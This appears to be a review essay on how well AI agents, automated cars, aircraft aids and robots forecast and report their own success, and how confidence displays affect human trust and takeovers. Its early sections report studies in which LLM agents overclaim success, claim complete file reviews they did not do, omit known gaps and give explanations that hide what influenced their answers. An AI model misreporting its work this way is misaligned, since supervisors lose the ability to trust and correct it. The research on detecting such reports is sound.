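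Overconfidence remains severe on very hard problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it had at least an even chance of settling. They excluded 13 that had already been solved or had no clear answer as stated. The model's forecasts for the remaining 87 averaged 62%, but it settled nine, or 10%. The forecasts still helped separate the problems it settled from those it didn't, with an AUROC of 0.71. Attempting only the 17 problems with forecasts of 75% or more, 20% of the total, would have produced four of the nine solutions.

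Nine successes are too few to estimate the AUROC precisely. The model's choice of problems also explains part of the gap. The model picked conjectures it predicted it would settle, so its selection was bound to include many whose difficulty it had underestimated. A supervisor who delegates whatever tasks the agent predicts it can do would face the same selection effect.

Small, cheap models tend to be worse forecasters. *Blind Spots* (2026) had models forecast their success from the task description alone, on two sets of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a computer. The large model GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 points on one set and 15 on the other, and the small Qwen3.5-9B by 38 and 41. This matters for systems that start with a small model and call on a larger one only when the small one forecasts that it will fail.

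The claim that forecasts aren't improving is out of date given the newer tests, which also suggest that AUROCs close to 0.5 are no longer typical. But none of these tests repeats Kaddour and colleagues' experiment with newer models, so it is unclear how much forecasts of programming success have improved.

### Progress reports in simulated homes

A supervisor may also want to know how a task is going. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, as household agents in a simulator. Each attempted 100 tasks, which ranged from waving to cleaning up a stain with a mop and then sitting down. In about half the runs, the experimenters made actions fail, for example by leaving a door shut or making the agent drop what it was holding. The agent got no error message, but in most cases its next camera image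 and list of visible objects showed the failure.

At every step, the agent reported which parts of the task were complete, which parts it expected to complete by the end, and whether its last action had led to progress, a setback or no change. It also stated its confidence in each report. The correct answers came from the simulator.

All eight models judged the final result more accurately after the task than before it, whereas Kaddour and colleagues' programming models were no more accurate after seeing finished work. A likely reason is that a household agent can see whether the mop is in its hand, but a reviewer who can't run a program has to work out what it will do. The eight models still overestimated what they had achieved, with calibration errors of 9.2 to 35.4 percentage points after the task.

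Reports of current progress became less accurate, and in the last third of a run the models overstated how much they had completed by 11 to 22 percentage points. They often reported progress when nothing relevant had changed. One model, told to eat bread, ate an aubergine and reported progress with 96% confidence. Acting on the wrong object like this accounted for 71% of GPT-6 Luna's false progress reports. GPT-6.1 Terra's most common error was to act on the right object without meeting the task's conditions, such as sitting down before closing the door.

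The models also missed setbacks, which is when a supervisor most needs a fault report. One agent dropped its bread, concluded from its empty hand that it had eaten, and reported progress with 88% confidence, although the bread was visible on the floor. Another dropped a mop it needed and reported "no change" with 99% confidence.

Such mistakes also affected the forecasts. When a false progress report coincided with a change to the forecast, predicted completion rose by 31 percentage points on average and forecast accuracy fell by 27. A supervisor who saw both might think the forecast confirmed the progress report, though both came from the same mistake.

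The stated confidence was still informative, with AUROCs from 0.69 to 0.86 for reports made after the task. These aren't directly comparable with the AUROCs from the programming tests, because they measure how well confidence predicts whether the report was right, not whether the task succeeded. The wide range of difficulty also makes good and bad reports easier to tell apart.

Yang and colleagues also tried rescaling the agents' confidence, fitting the curve on some tasks and testing it on others. Calibration error after the task fell to between 8.6 and 13.9 points. For Gemini's reports of what its last action had changed, rescaling reduced calibration error to 0.03 points, but only by giving every report nearly the same confidence. Within a run, Gemini's confidence separated correct reports from incorrect ones no better than chance.

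### Faults and gaps that agents don't report

An agent can mislead its supervisor by saying nothing. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review collections of files, such as a billing system's code or a set of mathematical proofs, and to describe the scope of their review. All the files fitted within the amount of text each model could handle at once. The researchers checked the logs to see which files each agent had opened, and counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line unique to that file.

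Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs, or 68%. They disclosed the gap in 20% of those incomplete reviews, didn't mention it in 28%, and claimed that the review was complete in 53%. The share of incomplete reviews in which the agent misled the reader, by a false claim or by omission, ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Grok 4.6 rarely made false claims but often left the gap out, so counting only false claims would have made it seem much more honest than it was.

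The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed these defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. Requiring agents to delegate parts of the work to other agents increased the number of files read, but most of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading.

Developers have found the same problem in their own models. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding work. Anthropic acknowledges in its documentation that Claude Opus 5 can pass on claims from the agents it delegates to without checking them, so a supervisor may receive a false report second-hand. Asking agents to disclose what they covered isn't enough to prevent misleading reports. The file-review test included that instruction, and most of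 the incomplete reviews were still misleading.

Sometimes an agent notices a sign of a fault but misinterprets it. In one of Garikaparthi and colleagues' runs, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was training a model when the log file stopped growing at 12:57 p.m. The agent checked the file at least six times between 8:46 and 10:13 that evening and found the same size and timestamp each time. It remarked that the timestamp was stuck, but suggested that the computer was holding back output to write later, and kept waiting even though the training had crashed. An instruction to disclose known problems would not have fixed this, because the agent had drawn the wrong conclusion from the evidence.

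### Explanations that leave out the cause

Researchers can check an agent's forecast against the result and its work report against the log, but no log records why the agent chose an action. To test whether an explanation is faithful, they ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful explanation should mention it.

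Turpin and colleagues established the approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They steered GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 towards wrong answers, for instance by suggesting one or by making "A" the right answer in every worked example. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The models' step-by-step explanations gave plausible arguments for the wrong answers and almost never mentioned the influence.

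Later models that write out long reasoning before answering did better, but still poorly. Chen, Benton and colleagues tested two of them with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time. Both models are now old, so these rates may not hold for current agents.

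The test can show that an explanation is unfaithful, but passing it is only weak evidence of faithfulness, because an explanation that mentions the planted hint may still leave out other causes. The test also uses multiple-choice questions, whereas agents now carry out long tasks in which one explanation may cover hundreds of actions.

For those tasks, researchers have mostly asked whether an agent's account is accurate. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports from real programming sessions with records of what the agents had done. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports. They also studied 339 such claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after users challenged them. Of these, 69% overstated the agent's success, and others gave faulty technical explanations.

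In one session, a user reported that a program's database tables were missing. The agent added code to create them and explained that the tables would now exist before the program needed them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the new code skipped every instruction to create a table that began with a comment, and all of them did. The agent probably did add the code for the reason it gave, so its explanation may well have been faithful, but what it told the user about the program was false. Restarting the server revealed the error, which a hint test would not have caught. This supports Fok and Weld's argument that people benefit most from explanations they can check.

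Software can do some of this checking. Yang, He and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to build a detector that splits a report into separate claims and compares each one with the agent's records. On 419 reports, it scored 93% on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising accurate and inaccurate reports. The same model scored about 13 points lower when the researchers simply asked it to find unfaithful claims. The detector needs the full record of the agent's work. A supervisor can use it to check whether the agent ran a test, but not why the agent chose that test.

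## Confidence displays in aircraft and cars

In a simulator, the experimenter controls when the automation fails and what its display shows beforehand. The display can therefore be made accurate, so researchers can test whether people use it well. They have mostly done this with pilots and drivers. The automation shows a running estimate of how well it is performing, and the person can watch more closely, reject its advice or take the controls.

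### Pilots in icing conditions

Ice on an aircraft can make it stall. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, gave 30 instructor pilots an automated aid for detecting and responding to ice. Each pilot flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability. The other half saw the aid's confidence in its ability to handle the current icing encounter, and the experimenters kept this information up to date.

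Pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls, were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. According to *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems* (Price, 2012), the aid was right 70% of the time, and the updated display also showed its confidence on the previous four trials. Pilots who knew only the overall figure made twice as many errors and were more likely to follow wrong advice, especially when they were busy.

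Both groups had reliability information, so the comparison shows what case-by-case confidence adds for people who already know that the aid is fallible. The overall figure of 70% was accurate, but like any constant forecast, it couldn't help pilots decide which advice to follow. A general loss of trust doesn't easily explain why the pilots with case-by-case confidence had fewer stalls. Pilots who simply trusted the aid less would have rejected good advice along with the bad, and most of the advice was good. The most likely explanation is better resolution, although the experiment can't separate the effect of the current estimate from that of the recent history beside it.

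The experiment is less informative about how much attention the display required. Pilots also had to watch a panel for an equipment failure, which happened once per session. Every pilot in both groups missed it. McGuirl and Sarter took this as a sign that the display added no burden. Price objects that a test everyone fails can't show a difference between the groups.

### Choosing a drug plan

Price's own experiment, for a dissertation at Clemson University supervised by the psychologist Richard Pak, included a group that received advice without a confidence display, which earlier work had lacked. One hundred people aged 18 to 27 chose among 15 prescription drug insurance plans. Each question set criteria, such as the most coverage with a monthly premium under $325. A program suggested a plan, and participants had 45 seconds to accept it, reject it and choose another, or look at some alternatives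 before deciding.

Eighty participants saw the program's confidence (25%, 50% or 75%) as a number, a pie chart, a verbal grade or a cartoon face. The other 20 saw no confidence display. In half of the 60 trials, the program's suggestions were right as often as its stated confidence implied. In the other half, they were right 67% of the time, whatever the display showed.

The form of the display made no significant difference to trust or performance, and people with a display did no better overall than people without one. When the stated confidence was accurate, people with a display chose the right plan about 71% of the time and people without one 69% of the time. When it was uninformative, the figures were 78% and 80%. Price also scored reliance on each suggestion from 1 (rejected at once) to 4 (accepted at once):

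| Average reliance score | 25% confidence | 50% confidence | 75% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate confidence, displayed | 2.10 | 2.62 | 3.15 |
| Accurate confidence, not displayed | 2.18 | 2.49 | 2.94 |
| Uninformative confidence, displayed | 2.65 | 3.38 | 3.13 |
| Uninformative confidence, not displayed | 2.78 | 3.54 | 2.99 |

The top two rows show that people accepted fewer suggestions when the program was less accurate, even when they couldn't see its confidence. They could check a suggested plan against the table of plans on the screen.

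The bottom two rows point to a flaw in the experiment. Here the program was equally accurate at all three levels, and the 20 people without a display could not tell which level applied. Yet they relied on the program much more at the 50% level than at the 25% level, probably because the questions assigned to each level differed in difficulty or some other way. Price concludes that a misleadingly low confidence display caused distrust and worse decisions, but that conclusion is undermined because reliance dipped in the same way among people who saw no display.

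The null result doesn't prove that the displays had no effect, because a comparison group of twenty people is small. Reliance followed the program's accuracy slightly more closely with each of the four displays (correlations of 0.28 to 0.32) than without one (0.21), though the differences weren't statistically significant. The displays may have affected opinions more than behaviour. When the stated confidence was accurate, people who could see it gave higher trust ratings when it was higher, but ratings in the group without a display didn't differ significantly between confidence levels.

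### Why the results differ

In the drug-plan task, people had all the information they needed to judge the advice. Finding the best of 15 plans in 45 seconds was hard, but checking one suggested plan against a few criteria was much easier, so a confidence display could add little. The icing task required expertise and had no single right answer, and a pilot might find out that a response was wrong only by trying it.

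This explanation is plausible, but neither experiment tested it. The experiments also differed in the participants' expertise and in the consequence of an error, which was a stall in one and a lower score in the other. Price's participants learned after every trial whether they had been right, which helped them judge the program without a display. A better test would vary only how easily people could check the advice.

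In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, Spain and Bliss (2009) showed 41 students a simulated radar image for one second. After it disappeared, a program reported a possible target with 75%, 50% or 25% confidence. The students could not check the report before saying whether they thought a target was there. The images contained targets exactly as often as the program's confidence implied.

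The students followed the display closely. With clear images, they reported a target in 77% of trials at 75% confidence, 52% at 50% and 34% at 25%. They also made more false reports as the displayed confidence rose, seeing a target in 63% of empty images at 75% confidence and 26% at 25%. Spain and Bliss count these errors as a drawback of the display, but some were reasonable, because when three in four images contain a target, the best answer for a doubtful image is that it contains one.

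A clearer problem appeared with poor images, when the students had little to go on except the program's confidence. The display moved their answers in the right direction, but they didn't use its probabilities to make the best decisions. When the program's confidence was 25%, they still reported a target about 40% of the time. The published averages imply that they were right in slightly more than half of these trials, but they would have been right in 75% if they had always answered "no target".

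### Lower trust and safer takeovers

An automated car drives itself, often while the driver does something else. The driver has no advice to accept or reject but must be ready to take over. Researchers often judge takeovers by time to collision, the number of seconds before the car would hit an obstacle if neither changed speed or direction. The smallest value during a takeover shows how close the car came to a crash.

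Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, tested a symbol of a face with an uncertain expression, which appeared when the automation was uncertain. The symbol came with no spoken or written reason for the uncertainty. Drivers who saw it had a longer time to collision when the automation failed. They were also more aware of the traffic situation, knew more about the automation's limits, and reported trusting the automation more.

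In the same year, Helldin and colleagues tested a display with 59 drivers in simulated snow. The display used seven bars on the dashboard to show how well the car could cope, according to *Augmented Reality Displays for Communicating Uncertainty Information in Automated Driving* (Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, 2018). Drivers with the bars trusted the car less than those without them. They also spent more time looking away from the road, yet they took over faster.

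So trust rose in one experiment and fell in the other, while takeovers improved in both. Jansen, Colley and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction*, suggest that the bars may have reduced trust because they didn't show why the car was uncertain. They also cite a 2022 experiment by Peintner and colleagues in which bars and percentages both lowered trust.

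Alternatively, the drivers may have started out trusting the car too much. Suppose a car can cope with 98% of clear stretches of road and 70% of snowy ones, but a driver estimates 95% for both. An accurate display corrects these estimates to 98% and 70%. If the two kinds of road are equally common, the driver's average trust falls from 95% to 84%, although both estimates have become more accurate. The same display would raise the average trust of a driver who had estimated 60% for both. A rise or fall in average trust therefore doesn't show whether trust has become better calibrated.

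Helldin's drivers trusted the car less but looked away more, possibly because they were relying on the display to alert them when they needed to look up. That would be an efficient way to supervise a car, but it is safe only if the display gives enough warning before a failure.

Two other simulator experiments suggest that much depends on the display's accuracy. Lee and Pitts, in *Sometimes right, sometimes wrong*, found that 20 drivers made more correct takeover decisions and trusted the car more when its stated confidence matched its reliability. *An Exploratory Study of Driver Response to Reduced System Confidence Notifications* examined notices that appeared when an automated car became less confident of staying in its lane. When the notices were a poor guide to the need for a takeover and the cause of the drift was hard to see, drivers were least likely to take over before the car drifted,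 and some responded later. Delayed responses were less common when the notices matched the need perfectly. The paper discusses these results as a "cry wolf" effect, which also affects alarms that state how likely a fault is.

### Driving in fog

*Automation Transparency* (Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, 2019) measured attention and workload as well as trust and takeovers. Thirty-four people supervised a simulated car on a British motorway for 20 minutes at 70 mph while doing a visual search task on a tablet. Fog varied in four steps, with visibility between about 90 and 1,000 metres. One group also saw an animated heartbeat on the dashboard, with a number beside it. The displayed rate rose from 50 beats per minute in clear conditions to 140 in the thickest fog, and the display flashed red for half a second with each increase.

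The experimenters periodically asked drivers to rate, as a percentage, how much they trusted the car to drive safely. Trust fell as the fog thickened among drivers who had the display, but hardly changed among those who didn't. The display responded only to visibility, and all the drivers could see the fog through the windscreen. But some may not have known that fog can impair a car's sensors. The display made that connection clear, and its red flash also drew their attention.

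Drivers with the display spent about 22 percentage points more of their time looking at the road in the thickest fog than in clear conditions. The attention of drivers without it didn't change significantly. When the experimenters paused the simulation without warning and blanked the screens, drivers with the display also answered more questions about the traffic correctly than those without it.

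Near the end of the drive, in the thickest fog, the car asked the driver to take over seven seconds before it would hit a stopped vehicle. The smallest time to collision averaged 2.8 seconds with the display and 1.6 seconds without it. Drivers with the display also swerved less sharply. They didn't react significantly faster, which suggests that the display helped by better preparing them for what to do.

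### What one failure can show

Kunze and colleagues staged only one failure because real automation rarely fails several times in 20 minutes. People are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare, so a simulated car that failed repeatedly would have kept drivers unusually alert. Even so, these drivers were probably more prepared for a failure than most, because they had been told that the car could fail and had practised several emergency manoeuvres.

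Testing each driver with a single failure can show whether a display prepares people for an event they aren't expecting at that moment. But one takeover per driver gives an imprecise result. The reported statistics imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 2.1 seconds for the difference in time to collision, so the true benefit could be large or barely noticeable.

The experiment also doesn't show whether the display helped because it was accurate or merely because it was alarming at the right moment, since the failure came when the displayed heart rate was at its highest. A display stuck at 140 beats per minute for the whole drive might have led to an equally safe takeover, at least the first time. Testing whether drivers rely on the car when they should would require some failures when the display shows low uncertainty and many uneventful periods when it shows high uncertainty.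 Researchers could then compare how often drivers respond too late with how often they take over needlessly.

The changes in attention and trust are better evidence that drivers didn't just become more cautious in general, since both changed with visibility. But the car drove without fault in every condition until the single failure, so the experiment provides no success rates to compare with the trust ratings. Kunze and colleagues assume the car was less capable in fog, and on that basis call the drivers' trust better calibrated. The assumption is reasonable, but a driver who reported 40% trust in thick fog might still have been far too pessimistic. All the drivers also experienced the fog levels in the same order, with the most critical conditions near the end, so the effects of visibility are hard to separate from those of time spent in the car.

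Better-adjusted trust doesn't always make driving safer. In a thesis on automated driving, Dikmen tested augmented-reality cues that showed what an automated car could sense by overlaying information on the driver's view of the road. Drivers liked the cues and adjusted their trust better with them, but the cues had no major safety benefit.

### The work of watching a display

Kunze and colleagues' drivers took over more safely with the display, but using it took more effort. They solved fewer search tasks than the other group even in good visibility, when the display showed no cause for concern. Before the takeover request, they spent about 12% of their time looking at the display and not the road. They reported significantly more effort, and in interviews they particularly disliked having to keep checking for changes. They weren't significantly more frustrated, and their heart rates didn't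 differ from the other group's.

This seems to conflict with Helldin's result, in which drivers with a display had more time for other things. The experiments differed in the display, the weather and the other tasks, so the cause isn't clear. Both displays were on the dashboard, so location alone can't explain the difference. The search task may have made the heartbeat display especially disruptive, because drivers couldn't look at both at once.

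Much of the appeal of automated driving is that the driver can do something else, and a display that keeps the driver busy takes away some of that freedom. If keeping the driver busy is also how the display makes takeovers safer, a simple instruction to watch the road might work as well. The fairest test would compare drivers who spend equal time watching, with and without a display. If the display still improved takeovers, it would be helping drivers watch at the right times.

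One way to reduce the effort is to put the information where drivers are already looking. In 2018, Kunze and colleagues asked 46 people to rank images of a road with coloured, moving or otherwise altered overlays by how urgent they seemed. Changes of hue gave the clearest order. The researchers asked about urgency because participants in pilot tests had struggled with the ideas of "system uncertainty" and "reliability". Even an accurate confidence display is of little use to drivers who don't understand what it measures. The experiment tested only whether people could put the images in order, so it doesn't show that coloured overlays make takeovers safer.

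*An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs* (2024) evaluates three designs intended to guide drivers' eyes to the road while they do another task on a head-up display, which projects images into their forward view. Kunze (2019), in *Enhancing user experience and safety in the context of automated driving*, argues that displays drivers must look at directly are likely to fail when drivers are busy, because busy drivers will miss changes. Kunze and colleagues earlier proposed lights at the edge of the driver's vision and vibrations in the seat as alternatives.

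### Repeated use

Drivers may also stop checking a display if the car keeps performing safely. In real use, a driver might see a confidence display every day for months without a failure, but most simulator experiments last an hour or two. Jansen and colleagues studied somewhat longer use. Every morning and evening for three days, fifty people in the United States watched online videos of drives through Ulm, Germany, and imagined they were passengers in an automated car.

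In the videos, software coloured the vehicles, pedestrians and traffic signs it had recognised, and placed icons above pedestrians to show whether it predicted they would cross. The videos showed no confidence figure, and viewers could infer uncertainty only from the software's mistakes, such as a cyclist coloured in the wrong place or a misplaced icon. This took more work than reading a heartbeat or a row of bars, because viewers had to notice the mistakes and decide what they implied about the car.

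Average trust rose from 3.43 out of 5 on the first day to 3.92 on the third, and participants also felt safer and found the car more predictable. Their mental workload and awareness of the situation didn't change significantly. But everyone saw the visualisations, so the rise in trust may have come from watching the car complete repeated drives without an accident. Participants had no controls to take over, so their reliance on the car couldn't change. The results don't show whether their trust was closer to the car's real ability on the third day than on the first. The software was the same throughout, so any gain in calibration would have had to come from participants who had underrated the car at the start.

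## Robots that forecast their own success

In most of the aircraft and car experiments, the experimenters decided what the confidence display showed, but a working robot has to compute its own forecast. In 2015, Hutchins, Cummings and colleagues proposed indicators of "machine self-confidence" that would alert a supervisor to gaps in a machine's perception or decision-making. Designers had to set the indicators' values by hand for each system.

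*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes a successor called Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, in which the robot calculates the values from its own planning software. The robot rates five things: how good the outcome is likely to be, how close its planner comes to a trusted one, how well its model of the world matches reality, whether it has understood what the user wants, and how it has done on similar tasks. The experiments with people have mostly used the outcome rating, which is a success forecast.

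### From simulated drives to a grade

To produce the forecast, the robot simulates its plan many times and scores each run. The user sets the lowest acceptable score. G is the average amount by which runs exceed that score, counting runs below it as zero. L is the average amount by which runs fall short, counting runs above it as zero. In its simplest form, the rating is

rating = (G − L) / (G + L)

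The rating is +1 if no run falls short, 0 if gains and shortfalls balance, and −1 if no run exceeds the minimum. Software then converts the rating into a grade. In the 2022 crater experiment by Conlon and colleagues, a rating above 0.75 was "very good", 0.25 to 0.75 was "good", −0.25 to 0.25 was "fair", −0.75 to −0.25 was "bad", and anything lower was "very bad".

In that experiment's scoring, the robot gained 100 points for reaching the goal, lost 100 for driving into a crater and lost 1 for each move. Suppose a successful drive takes 30 moves and scores 70, a failed one ends after 15 moves and scores −115, and the lowest acceptable score is 0. If 80 of 100 simulated drives succeed, G is 0.8 × 70 = 56 and L is 0.2 × 115 = 23. The rating is 33/79, or 0.42, which is "good". Other success rates give these results:

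| Simulated drives that succeed | G | L | Rating | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 of 100 | 66.5 | 5.75 | 0.84 | Very good |
| 80 of 100 | 56 | 23 | 0.42 | Good |
| 60 of 100 | 42 | 46 | −0.05 | Fair |
| 40 of 100 | 28 | 69 | −0.42 | Bad |
| 10 of 100 | 7 | 103.5 | −0.87 | Very bad |

The rating depends heavily on the user's minimum and isn't a probability. If the user wanted at least 60 points, the robot that succeeds 80 times in 100 would drop from "good" to "bad", because its successes would clear the minimum by only 10 points. A supervisor who doesn't know the minimum can't tell what "good" means. Israelsen and colleagues accept that people have to supply these standards, and that it could take a lot of work to find evaluators who know enough to do so without bias.

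The formula above comes from their paper because the version printed in the 2022 study can't be right. That version puts the ratio of gains to shortfalls into an S-shaped curve that is supposed to run from −1 to +1. But the ratio never changes sign, so the result covers only half of that range, and the formula can't produce both "very good" and "very bad" grades. Participants saw computed grades at both ends, so the mistake is probably in the printed formula, not the software.

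Errors in the robot's model also affect a forecast made this way. If the model leaves out a patch of debris, none of the 100 simulated drives will include it. Developers can look for such errors by comparing forecasts with results. Israelsen and colleagues suggest using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast of success scores 0.04 if the robot succeeds and 0.64 if it fails.

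A second model can sometimes correct poor forecasts. In *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment*, Cao, Crandall and Goodrich trained one to judge a robot's self-assessments in a simulated navigation task and a manipulation task with a robot arm. The model calibrated the forecasts as well as Platt scaling did. Unlike Platt scaling, it could also separate successes from failures very well when the original forecasts did not.

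Even a forecast that passes these tests may not help the person who reads it. *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-Robot Teams* (Norton, Admoni and colleagues, 2021) defines proficiency self-assessment as a robot's ability to predict, estimate or measure how well it can do a task in a given setting. The paper proposes separate measures for the robot's assessment, its communication of the assessment, the person's understanding of it, and the robot's perception of the person's intentions and judgements. The Brier score covers only the robot's assessment, so researchers need experiments with people to find out what they understand and do.

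### Steering past craters

Conlon and colleagues recruited 155 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid online jobs. Participants had to get the simulated robot across a grid to a goal. They could switch between automatic and manual control or abort the mission. Their map showed only the ground near the robot and the ground it had already covered. The robot had planned its route using the full layout, so a computed forecast could give participants information they didn't have.

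One group of participants got forecasts based on the simulations, and another got one of the five grades picked at random. The experimenters also varied the robot's driving, so that some participants had a robot that followed its plan and others had one that did so only half the time and otherwise chose its moves at random. Everyone also did a set of drives without forecasts. Participants didn't know which kind of robot or forecast they had.

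Participants started each drive with 5 bonus points. They lost all 5 for a crater, 3 for aborting, and 0.1 for each manual move. Aborting left them with 2 points, and so did a successful manual drive of 30 moves. Letting the robot drive the whole way was better than aborting if its chance of success was above 40%. In the worked example, the grade "bad" begins just below 50%, so a participant who aborted at every "bad" forecast would have given up on some drives worth attempting.

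Fewer missions failed with computed forecasts than with none, but more were aborted before reaching the goal, perhaps because people learned from a bad forecast that the route was difficult. Cramér's V (the strength of an association, from 0 to 1) was 0.22 for this change, compared with 0.35 for the difference between the well-driven and badly driven robots. The 0.22 covers the whole mix of successes, failures and aborts, so it doesn't measure how many more robots reached the goal.

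The analysis treated about 900 drives as independent, although each person did about eight, which makes the result look more certain than it is. It also left out the random forecasts, which were the most needed comparison. A random warning can also make a careless operator slow down and take the controls, so without that comparison the lower failure rate can't be credited to the accuracy of the forecasts.

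Participants also rated the robot's reliability and capability. Ratings were slightly higher with computed forecasts than with none, but neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.25 for reliability and 0.06 for capability). The tests were for increases only, which makes significance easier to reach. The paper's abstract nevertheless lists "small increases in self-reported trust" among its results. Better driving by the robot had a much larger effect, raising both ratings by about one standard deviation.

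*'I'm Confident This Will End Poorly'* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) also reports better performance and increased trust in an online navigation study. The same three researchers published both papers in the same year, and the experiments look alike, so this one shouldn't count as an independent replication.

### Trusting the forecast or trusting the robot

Participants did more of the driving themselves when the forecast was "bad" or "very bad", and left more of it to the robot when the forecast was "fair" or better. They tended to follow the forecast whether the software had computed it or picked it at random.

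This result matters most for trust calibration because it separates trust in the forecast from trust in the robot. A person who takes the controls after a "very bad" forecast distrusts the robot's driving because they trust its forecast. The questionnaire asked about the robot in general, but Conlon and colleagues suspect that participants thought only of its driving when they answered. They propose developing a scale for trust in a robot's reasoning. Until researchers measure the two separately, they could see no change in trust scores and miss a large change in reliance.

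Operators also need to calibrate their trust in the forecast itself, and in the half of the experiment with random forecasts, they trusted it too much. An operator who lets the robot drive whenever a random forecast is "fair" or better will do so on about three routes in five, regardless of how hard the routes are. The operator's choices follow the forecast consistently, but their resolution is zero. Someone who checked only whether control matched the forecast would mistake this for good judgement.

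Participants' belief in the forecasts was still fairly reasonable, because the instructions had explained what each grade meant and nobody had suggested that the grades might be random. People saw forecasts on only about four drives. On average, between one and two of those would have been "bad" or "very bad" by chance, and a participant who took over would have learned nothing from them. The remaining two or three drives are too few to show that a forecast is useless, since even an accurate "good" is sometimes followed by a crater. The experiment shows that people believe a robot's forecast by default, but not how long they would keep believing a bad one.

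Some of the computed forecasts may also have been inaccurate. According to the paper, the simulations used the robot's full driving plan. If so, the forecasts for the robot that made random moves were based on a much better driver than the one participants had.

Desai and colleagues had found a similar separation between behaviour and trust with a real robot in *Impact of Robot Failures and Feedback on Real-Time Trust* (2013). When the robot signalled its confidence while driving, people changed how they divided control with it, but this change was independent of their trust. The researchers asked about trust during and after the drive, and the later questionnaire masked the trust people had lost when the robot failed early on. The questionnaires in the crater experiment came after each set of drives, so they could have missed such changes.

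Some people question a robot's forecast when they have something to compare it with. Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues recruited 112 people online for *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026) and analysed the answers of 101. Participants judged robots doing 16 household tasks, such as moving a bottle of tea to a refrigerator door. Before some tasks they saw the robot's estimated success rate, its record on a similar task, a description of a likely failure, or some combination of these. The "estimates" were the robots' success rates in published tests, so they were more accurate than a robot's own forecasts might be.

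People's trust and confidence rose with the stated success rate, and one participant wrote that an estimate below 70% "felt iffy". In written comments, 18 people said they trusted the estimates and 11 were sceptical of them. Thirty people preferred the estimates and 31 preferred the real records.

The estimate was the only kind of information that significantly improved predictions of whether the robot would succeed. People who had it were right 61.9% of the time, but predicting success every time would have been slightly more accurate, since the robots succeeded about 66% of the time on average. The score is low partly because Sheidlower and colleagues inferred predictions from a five-point confidence question and counted "neutral" as a prediction of failure, although a person who thought success slightly more likely than not might well have chosen it.

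When participants were most confident, the estimate averaged only about 76%, which the paper calls a possible miscalibration. This is weak evidence of overtrust, because an answer of "strongly agree" doesn't correspond to any particular probability.

### Approving deliveries

Israelsen and colleagues also describe an earlier online experiment in which 255 people supervised a simulated delivery vehicle that had to avoid capture by a pursuer. Participants saw a map and either authorised or cancelled the delivery. The penalty was small for cancelling and large for authorising a delivery that ended in capture. Some participants also saw the outcome forecast, a rating of the vehicle's planner, or both, while a control group saw neither.

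People who saw both ratings completed more deliveries on average than the other groups. Participants couldn't intervene after authorising a delivery, so their driving skill didn't affect the result as it could in the crater experiment. But people can also complete more deliveries by authorising more of them, good and bad. A stronger test would have also simulated the cancelled deliveries to see how many would have succeeded.

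The group with both ratings reported slightly more trust. Israelsen and colleagues interpret the small size of the increase as a sign that people's expectations were reasonably well calibrated for a difficult task. But as in the driving experiments, a change in average trust doesn't show whether calibration improved. Showing that would require separate trust ratings for each map.

### Updating the forecast during a task

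A forecast made before the robot sets off can soon become out of date. In *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023) designed a robot that makes a new forecast when it observes something its earlier predictions made unlikely. For each observation, the robot adds up the probabilities it had assigned to all the less likely observations. If the total is below a threshold, it runs its simulations again.

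For example, suppose the threshold is 5% and the robot predicted a 60% chance of seeing no craters at a certain point, 25% of seeing one, 12% of seeing two and 3% of seeing three. If it sees one, the less likely observations (two or three craters) add up to 15%, so it keeps its old forecast. If it sees two, the only less likely observation is three craters, at 3%, so it makes a new forecast. A surprising observation indicates only that the robot's model may be wrong, so the robot needs the new simulations to work out whether its chances have become better or worse.

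In the 2023 experiment, which had no human participants, a simulated robot used its forecasts to choose the most promising of three delivery points. When the obstacles moved partway through, robots that updated their forecasts made significantly more deliveries than robots that forecast only at the start, but there was no difference when nothing moved. Only the robots that updated their forecasts could change destination, so the gain came from the combination of new forecasts and the freedom to act on them.

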